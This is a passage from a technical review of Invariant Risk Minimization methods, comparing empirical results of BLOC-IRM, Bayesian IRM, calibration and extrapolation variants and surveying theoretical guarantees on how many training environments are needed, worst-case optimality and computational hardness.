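But repeated runs capture only part of the uncertainty, because all ten use the same test images. PACS has about 10,000 images, so if a fifth were used for testing, 0.36 points would be about seven images. The paper also gives three different averages for Fishr with full-batch training on Colored MNIST: 67.05%, 67.49% and 67.88%. They span 0.8 points, which is more than many of the differences between methods.

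The results also call for caution because Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, BLOC-IRM, which had the highest average on all seven datasets. They wrote their own version of Sparse IRM because its code was not yet public, and they translated the game's code to another software library. On ColoredObject, their Sparse IRM averaged 65.0% with a gap of 4 points, so it cannot have scored above 69% in any of the 19 environments, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported 87.4% in one of them. The results for Bayesian IRM and IRMv1 are also well below those published earlier, so the whole training set-up must have differed. The ranking on this dataset may therefore not carry over to better-trained networks.

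Zhang and colleagues repeated the two coloured tests with imbalanced classes, digits or colours in training and concluded that BLOC-IRM kept its advantage each time. But in one of the six cases, V-REx scored slightly higher, with 66.5% against BLOC-IRM's 66.3%. The imbalances hurt the game most on Colored MNIST, where its score fell to about 62%.

### Wider networks and a known failure

Zhang and colleagues also varied the width of the Colored MNIST network. Nearly every method, including BLOC-IRM, lost accuracy when the layers had more than the standard 390 units. Bayesian IRM, Sparse IRM and BLOC-IRM performed best at 800 units and above. This supports the claims that Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM hold up better in large networks, although both still lost accuracy. BLOC-IRM's result is surprising because nothing in its design addresses memorization.

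In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested the setting in which Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can do worse than ERM, with 10% label noise and training flip rates of 20% and 25%. ERM averaged 83.1% accuracy with a gap of 13.8 points, IRMv1 76.9% with a gap of 27.7, and BLOC-IRM 84.2% with a gap of 11.0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BLOC-IRM's advantage over ERM is small. They did not report variation between runs or include the Bayesian or sparse methods.

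Accuracy does not measure this failure well. On the two-bit version of the problem, the ideal ERM predictor always follows shape, because shape outweighs colour whenever they conflict, so it scores 90% in every environment. Colour affects only its confidence. The gaps on real images probably come from digits that the networks cannot reliably classify by shape, where colour can decide the answer. Kamath and colleagues measured the loss, which also depends on confidence.

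### Calibration as a test of invariance

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares the calibration of ERM and five IRM methods. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If a model is calibrated in every environment, a given prediction means the same thing in each one, so the predictions satisfy IRM's invariance condition. A model can be invariant without being calibrated, for instance if it is overconfident by the same amount in every environment.

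Their main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

They repeated the analysis with equally filled bins and with the negative log-likelihood. They then treated low variance in calibration error across environments as evidence of invariance.

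Checking each level of confidence separately is stricter than IRMv1's penalty. It could detect the two-bit predictor that relies on colour, since how often each of its outputs is correct changes with the environment. But ECE adds up the errors, which discards some of this information. A model that is always 80% confident and is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another has an ECE of 0.1 in both, yet it is not invariant. Yoshida and Naganuma exclude such cases by assuming that networks are always overconfident.

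On Colored MNIST, IRMv1, Bayesian IRM and two other methods had similar calibration errors in training and test environments. ERM and the game were much worse calibrated at test time, and the game's results were also unstable. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that the game's separate classifiers overfit their own environments. They chose all the settings by test accuracy, so this ranking depends on having the reversed test data for tuning.

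The other three datasets were PACS, VLCS and Rotated MNIST, whose environments differ in the angle of the digits. Training stopped at a set validation accuracy, chosen to make the methods' test accuracies similar. The table gives accuracy and ECE in per cent, averaged over these datasets. IB-IRM is IRMv1 with an added penalty on the variance of the features, and PAIR balances the objectives of ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx.

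| Method | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Variance of ECE across environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 13.8 | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 11.0 | 20.2 |
| Ensemble game | 76.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| PAIR | 75.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 |

Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that IB-IRM comes closest to the aim of IRM. The game has a marginally lower ECE variance, but IB-IRM leads on the other two measures of calibration. With three runs per method, neither difference is reliable. More strikingly, ERM had a lower ECE variance than IRMv1, Bayesian IRM and PAIR. IRMv1's high average variance comes mostly from VLCS, where it was 66. Bayesian IRM's comes mostly from PACS, where its accuracy was also the lowest of the six methods at 67.2%.

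IB-IRM's result may have little to do with invariance. Like IRMv1, it uses a representation that outputs the prediction directly, so penalizing the variance of the features makes the predictions less extreme. This reduces overconfidence in every environment, even if the model still relies on shortcuts. At the extreme, a model that always predicted the overall class frequencies would be perfectly calibrated in any environment with those frequencies.

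### When environments are similar

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) attributes the weakness of IRMv1 to penalties that become too small when the training environments are similar or the network is large. The paper proves an upper bound on the penalty that is proportional to the training loss. This explains the small penalties in large networks, but the bound does not depend on how similar the environments are, and it is weak when noisy labels keep the loss high.

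Similar environments cause trouble for a different reason, because they shrink IRMv1's penalty. If the noise variances in the running example were 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 4, ERM would put more weight on the spurious feature, but its gradients in the two environments would be about a tenth as large. IRMv1 squares these gradients, so its penalty would be about 100 times smaller.

Yoshida and Slavakis respond by inventing more extreme environments from the existing ones. They first replace IRMv1's penalty with the average squared gradient of individual examples:

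$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X),\,Y)\big|^2\Big].$$

This quantity is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the environments' penalties is the penalty for a weighted mixture of their data. The weights must add up to 1, but some may be negative, so the mixture can lie outside the range of the real environments. One version of the method trains against the mixture with the largest penalty. The other uses the sum of the penalties plus their variance across environments.

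If the penalties are 0.3 and 0.2 and no weight may be below −1, the worst mixture has weights 2 and −1 and a penalty of 0.4. On Colored MNIST, putting weight 2 on the environment with a 20% flip rate and −1 on the one with a 10% flip rate simulates a flip rate of 30%. Yoshida and Slavakis tried no weight below −1 in their image experiments, so they simulated flip rates of at most 30%, far below the test rate of 90%. Reaching 90% would take weights of 8 and −7.

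They tested both versions on a simulated regression with five causes and five spurious features. A scale factor sets the standard deviation of the causes and of the noise in the spurious features. The factor was 0.2 in one environment and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the other. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficients on the causes.

| Scale in second environment | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-mixture version |
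|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

Extrapolation reduced the error every time, and by 72% in the middle setting. But setting all five coefficients to zero would give an error of 1, so none of the methods learned anything useful about the causes when the environments were most similar.

More environments help only if they add variety. IRMv1's error was 1.18 with five environments whose scales ran from 0.1 to 0.5, compared with 0.68 with three whose scales were between 0.1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on Colored MNIST, where IRMv1's average accuracy was 68.3% with two environments, at flip rates of 10% and 20%, and 67.1% when they added a third at 15%.

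Similar environments may be less of a problem for small models. When Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on text features, even a slight difference in the shortcut's strength between environments was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding it. Accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

### An independent rerun of BLOC-IRM

Yoshida and Slavakis also tested BLOC-IRM, which they did not design. They trained a ResNet-18 on four datasets, with three runs per method, and measured accuracy only in the unseen environment. The last column is the average after adding the variance version of their penalty.

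| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average | Average with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | – |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 51.2 | 64.2 | 65.7 |

BLOC-IRM was again the best of the original methods on Colored MNIST, but it fell 5.4 points below ERM on PACS and 6.5 points below it on VLCS. Its accuracy on VLCS also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. These results did not reproduce the small advantage on natural images that Zhang and colleagues reported. Both studies held out the same VLCS collection, so the choice of test environment cannot explain the disagreement on VLCS. Averaging over the training environments may have hidden part of the shortfall in the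 earlier study. The optimizers and penalty weights also differed.

The scores on the coloured datasets come from the usual single test at a flip rate of 90%, and Yoshida and Slavakis chose the settings using data from that test environment. Bayesian IRM's 75.5% on Colored Fashion MNIST is just above the 75% limit for a model that ignores colour. The difference may be due to chance or to a slight tendency to predict against the colour.

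Extrapolation raised each method's average by 0.7 to 1.5 points. For IRMv1, most of the gain came from Colored MNIST. The differences on PACS were well within the variation between runs. The evidence that large networks need the new penalty is also limited. Moving from a network with 0.3 million parameters to one with 11.7 million lowered IRMv1's Colored MNIST accuracy only from 65.7% to 64.7%, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.5. That test used all 50,000 training images, though, and memorization does the most harm when data are scarce.

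### What recent studies use

Most recent applied work still uses IRMv1, and new benchmarks seldom include the alternatives. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) includes nineteen algorithms for text classifiers whose data come from several sources, such as different hospitals. IRM is the only one from this family, with no game, bilevel, Bayesian or sparse version. Tan and colleagues found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. This approach needs no invariance penalty, but it requires knowing which correlation to remove.

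The same pattern holds outside text. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which trains image classifiers with visual explanations, uses IRMv1 as its IRM baseline. *RMBRec* (2026), on recommendation systems, calls IRMv1 the most widely adopted implementation of IRM. It compares IRMv1 with V-REx and with a weaker variant called IRMv2, which supposedly differs in having its classifier fixed at 1. But IRMv1 is normally defined that way too, so the comparison between the two is hard to interpret.

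*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) is one recent paper that does include the alternatives. It lists accuracies of 66.8% for IRM, 70.5% for meta-IRM and 69.8% for Bayesian IRM on Colored MNIST with reversed colours. These are within 0.2 points of the results first published for each method, so they add little new evidence. The paper's own method learns which environments to train on, and its IRM version uses the IRMv1 penalty.

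IRM cannot work in some comparisons. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) includes a version of Colored MNIST with a single training environment, where the colour is wrong in 5% of images, and a test environment where it is wrong in 95%. ERM and IRM both scored 5.0%. IRM needs at least two training environments to compare, so a better solver would not have changed the result.

IRMv1 can be enough when the environments expose the shortcut. The text study by Grunenwald and colleagues, which used no other IRM method, tested both planted shortcuts and a real association between gender and profession in online biographies. For ten pairs of professions, the researchers resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the association at test time. IRMv1 averaged 78.8% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for ERM, and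 did better on every pair. The gain was largest for professions with similar biographies, averaging 43.9 points, because ERM relied more on gender when the text offered fewer other clues.

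## What an exact solution would guarantee

Even an exact solution of the IRM problem on unlimited data would predict well in new environments only if two conditions held. Representations that are invariant across the training environments would have to stay invariant in the new ones, and the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk would have to be a good choice there too.

### How many environments a linear model needs

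Arjovsky and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind in 2019. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden variables $Z_1$ plus independent noise $\varepsilon$. The $d$ inputs $X$ are a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, which may be correlated with both $Z_1$ and the noise. The representation is also linear and has rank $r$, so it outputs $r$ linearly independent features. If there are more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments and they vary enough, a classifier that is optimal on this representation in all of them is also optimal in every other environment.

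Environments are "varied enough" if, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]x - \mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$, one for each environment, span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Randomly chosen covariance matrices satisfy this condition with probability 1, but real environments do not differ at random. In the running example, only the noise in $X_2$ changes, so for $x = (1, 0)$ the vector is $(1,1) - (0,1) = (1,0)$ in every environment. The condition for rank 1 therefore fails however many noise levels the training data include. Yet two noise levels are enough to single out $X_1$, so the condition is far from necessary.

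This theorem covers the exact problem with linear classifiers and, for $r = 1$, IRMv1 in the limit of a large penalty weight. It does not show which representation the objective selects. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* answers that question for a classification model in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and the same variance in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features.

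With more than $d_e$ training environments, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint with a non-zero classifier uses only invariant features, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer environments whose means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has strictly lower risk, so the exact solution relies on spurious features.

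The proof combines the spurious features into one that looks invariant. The best weight on a single Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. The proof therefore looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 along which this ratio is the same in every environment:

$$p^\top \mu_e = \tilde\mu\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

This is one linear equation per environment in $d_e$ unknowns, so it has a solution when there are no more environments than spurious features.

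For example, take one invariant feature with mean 1 for $y=+1$, and two spurious features with means (2, 1) in environment 1 and (1, 2) in environment 2. All three have variance 1. The best weights on the spurious features are (4, 2) in environment 1 and (2, 4) in environment 2, so neither is invariant. But their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 3 in both.

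| Predictor | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in environment 1 with the spurious means reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Invariant feature and sum (exact solution) | 99.0% | 6.8% |

A third environment with means (1, 0) would rule out the sum, because its best weight there is 1. A method that can only keep or drop features doesn't need the third environment, since it cannot form the sum. This is why FAIR and EILLS can succeed with two environments where an exact solver that can mix features fails.

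The same threshold applies to IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight, because for linear predictors its gradient condition permits the same solutions. This threshold is lower than the one in the 2019 theorem. With three invariant and six spurious features, and a representation that recovers the three invariant ones, the 2019 theorem requires more than nine environments, while seven are enough in this model. If those nine features were spread over 1,000 pixels, the theorem would require more than 1,300 environments, and its variety condition could not hold because the vectors would span at most nine dimensions.

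*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also includes a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. With fewer than six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM when the spurious correlations reversed, but with more than six it came close to the ideal invariant predictor. Even then, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

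### When two environments are enough

Colored MNIST has only two training environments, and Kamath and colleagues show why two can be enough. Their two-bit version has four possible inputs, which a representation can group in 15 ways. For any two different colour-flip rates, only three groupings satisfy the exact constraint: all inputs together, by shape, and by whether shape and colour agree. The first and third lead to predicting 0, so only the grouping by shape is useful. Two environments are also enough to determine the solutions of IRMv1's gradient condition, but these solutions include the predictor that relies on colour more than ERM does.

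They generalize this to families of environments with a finite number of possible inputs and labels. If the probability of every input and label is an analytic function of the environment's parameters, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, then almost any two training environments are enough to find all the invariances that the exact constraint can detect. This is because there are finitely many representations to rule out, and one that is not invariant across the family can look invariant in training only by coincidence. But linear mixtures of continuous features form a continuum, so the learner can tune one to look invariant in its training environments, as with the sum above.

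Their proof for IRMv1's condition requires training environments that fill a region of the parameter space. Continuity without analyticity is not enough, even for the exact constraint. They construct a continuous family in which training on every environment in the first quarter of the parameter range still gives the wrong set of invariant predictors.

### Minimizing the worst-case risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) give the strongest positive result for nonlinear models in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They split the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and consider all environments that share the same conditional distribution of the label given $X_1$. The representation and classifier may be any continuous functions. Under their assumptions, every exact solution minimizes the highest risk over all these environments, including those absent from the training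 data.

The first step of the proof shows that, for squared error, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]$. Any environment can be altered so that $X_2$ is independent of $X_1$ and the label, without changing the risk of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]$. In the altered environment, $X_2$ doesn't help predict the label, so no other predictor does better than $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]$.

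The second step shows that a representation that uses $X_2$ cannot be invariant across all the environments. If its output changed with $X_2$ at some value of $X_1$, one could build an environment where $X_2$ takes one value when the label lies in a certain range and another otherwise. A second environment would swap the two values. The same feature value would then mean that the label is inside the range in one environment and outside it in the other. Invariant representations must therefore be functions of $X_1$ alone, and the best predictor based on them is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]$.

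Most of the assumptions are mild. The training environments must together cover all values of $X_1$, and the representation must have more dimensions than $X_1$. For regression, the conditional density of the label must be continuous. For classification, at least two labels must be possible at every value of $X_1$.

The guarantee depends mainly on the remaining assumption, that every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. The sum of two spurious features violates this assumption. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found conditions on the training data that ensure it holds in their setting.

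The assumption is also stronger than necessary. Suppose a single spurious feature $z$ has mean $y\,m_e$ and variance 1. Its absolute value $|z|$ has the same distribution for both labels, so it passes the invariance test however many values of $m_e$ the training data include. In other environments in the full set, $|z|$ does predict the label, so the assumption fails. This failure is harmless because using $|z|$ would not lower the training risk of an exact solution.

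Toyota and Fukumizu also use a stricter definition of invariance, which requires the whole distribution of the label given the features to match across environments. IRM with squared error only requires the expected label given the features to match. If the label noise has variance 0.04 in one environment and 4 in another, $X_1$ satisfies IRM's constraint but not theirs. With two classes, the definitions coincide because the label's mean determines its distribution. Their theorem covers only the exact problem, not IRMv1.

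### Choosing the wrong invariant predictor

Even if the training environments reveal every invariance correctly, an exact solution may rely on a poor one. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with labels $-1$ and $+1$ and two features that take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, so each feature alone gives an invariant predictor. No invariant predictor uses both, because their joint relation to the label changes across environments.

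The environments differ in a parameter $\theta$ between −1/6 and 1/3, and $X_2$ is 0 with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$. When $X_2$ is 0, it gives no information about the label. With half the squared error as the loss, the predictor based on $X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the predictor based on $X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$.

| Environment | Loss of $0.3X_1$ | Loss of $0.3X_2$ | Loss of always predicting 0 |
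|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $\theta = -0.15$ | 0.470 | 0.457 | 0.500 |
| Training, $\theta = -0.05$ | 0.470 | 0.466 | 0.500 |
| New, $\theta = 0.30$ | 0.470 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

The exact problem selects $0.3X_2$, although $0.3X_1$ has the lower worst-case loss. IRMv1 with a large penalty weight would not select $0.3X_1$ either, because its condition also permits $0.3X_2$. This does not contradict Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, because the theorem's set of environments would include some where the relation between $X_2$ and the label changes.

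This failure is mild compared with a reversed shortcut, because $0.3X_2$ is the best function of $X_2$ in every environment and so never does worse than always predicting 0. Kamath and colleagues point out that requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every environment could avoid the problem. But that would rule out every predictor whenever the label frequencies differ between environments.

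### Nearly satisfying the constraint

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves its nonlinear result for predictors that almost satisfy the constraint. In the space of spurious features, it draws a ball around each class mean of each training environment. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor behaves like ERM.

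In high dimensions, moderately large balls contain nearly all the training data. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, balls of radius 14 leave out at most 0.0004% of it. The squared gradient shrinks with the square of this share, so the penalty is tiny. But with two training environments, if a new environment's class means are at least 34 away from all the training class means, the predictor matches ERM on about 98% of the new inputs. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 95%.

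The exact constraint would reject this predictor, because outside the balls the best classifier still differs between environments. The result therefore applies to penalized versions of IRM. The paper uses the gradient with respect to a whole vector of classifier weights, but IRMv1's gradient is the dot product of this gradient and the weights, so it is tiny too. Using spurious features outside the balls lowers the training risk roughly in proportion to the share of data there. As the number of spurious features grows, the penalty falls faster than this gain, so at any fixed penalty weight, enough spurious features would make the predictor preferable to the invariant one.

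The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists. A network would have to learn the boundaries of the balls from the few training examples outside them, and the proof gives no reason to expect that gradient descent would do so. An exact solver, by contrast, would have difficulty ruling this predictor out, because the number of examples needed to distinguish it from the invariant one grows exponentially with the number of spurious features.

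### How much data IRM needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and ERM need. It analyses a constrained form of IRMv1, which minimizes the risk while keeping the average squared gradient below a tolerance $\epsilon$, so its bounds do not cover the exact problem with a free nonlinear classifier.

If the expected label given all the inputs is the same in every environment, IRM has nothing to remove and both methods converge to the same predictor. The bounds are then almost identical unless $\epsilon$ is very small. With a million candidate predictors and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for IRM is about 4% higher.

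If some inputs are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. For linear models, IRM comes within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal coefficients if the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

where $L'$ limits the gradient of the loss, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate predictors and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. Halving the distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by 4, which multiplies the number of examples by 16. In ordinary regression, four times as many would do. This is an upper bound, and the rate proved for EILLS matches ordinary regression, so the invariance requirement itself does not seem to be responsible for the slower rate.

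The guarantee also requires many environments. Its variety condition implies the 2019 condition for rank 1, which fails in the running example, so the variety condition fails there too. If the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the hidden causes, the number of environments must grow like the $p$-th power of the number of inputs. For ten inputs and a quadratic, that is on the order of 100 environments.

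Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on variants of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 images. When the colour affected only which images entered the dataset, neither method was clearly better. IRM was far better than ERM on the original version. When the noise in the label also influenced the colour directly, IRM's error was 45%, barely better than guessing, and ERM's was 70%.

### How hard the search is

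Unlimited data would not remove the computational problem, because the NP-hardness result of Gu and colleagues assumes the covariances are known exactly. Their proof translates 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into a search for a subset of features that is invariant across two environments. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes all $k$ of its clauses hold, where each clause lists three conditions and holds if at least one of them does.

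The translation creates seven features for each clause, one for each way to satisfy it, plus a single extra feature for the whole formula. In environment 1 the features are uncorrelated and every feature has coefficient 1 in any subset that includes it, so an invariant subset must also have coefficients of 1 in environment 2. The covariances there allow this only if the subset contains the extra feature and exactly $k$ others, one per clause, that do not contradict one another. Each satisfying assignment therefore corresponds to exactly one invariant subset, so deciding whether such a subset exists is at least as hard as 3SAT.

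The proof for the case where the data identify the right answer uses a randomized version of this translation. The translation also shows that, with $d$ features, it is hard to find coefficients whose predictions differ from an invariant predictor's by less than $1/(20d)$ of the label's total mean square. These results apply to the exact problem restricted to selecting features, not to IRMv1 or to representations that mix features.

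In this construction no invariant subset has fewer than $k+1$ features, so checking small subsets reveals nothing. Gu and colleagues therefore propose a relaxation for cases where small subsets are informative. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|,$$

where $m$ is the number of environments. To find the weight $w_k(j)$, the method considers every subset of at most $k$ features that includes feature $j$. It measures how much each environment's best predictor on that subset differs from the pooled one, and keeps the smallest difference. A feature thus escapes the penalty if it belongs to at least one small invariant subset. Once the weights are known, the problem is convex.

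With $k = 1$ in the running example, $X_1$ has weight 0 and $X_2$ has weight 1/3.

| $\gamma$ | Coefficients on $(X_1, X_2)$ | Average training risk | Risk when $X_2$ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.71 | 2.06 |
| 1.5 | (0.86, 0.14) | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| 3 or more | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlike IRMv1, the method reaches the invariant predictor at a finite penalty weight. Smaller values of $\gamma$ give a compromise with ERM, which may be preferable if new environments resemble the old ones.

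The method recovers the true coefficients if every true feature belongs to an invariant subset of at most $k$ features and $\gamma$ is large enough. For $k = 1$, this condition can fail when two causes are correlated. Suppose $Y = X_a + X_b + \varepsilon$, where both causes have variance 1. If their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, the best coefficient on $X_a$ alone is 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The same holds for $X_b$, so neither cause is invariant alone, but the pair is invariant and $k = 2$ is enough. If ten causes were invariant only as a group, the method would have to check about 17 trillion groups of ten among 100 features.

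In 2025, Gu and colleagues applied the method with $k = 2$ to the daily returns of two property companies, training on two periods of 100 days. In the worst of four later periods, it explained 13.1% of the variance for one company and 4.8% for the other. The best competing method explained 5.1% for the first and did slightly worse than predicting 0 for the second. Gu and colleagues chose the penalty weights on a separate 200-day period between the training and test data, so tuning used a third environment.
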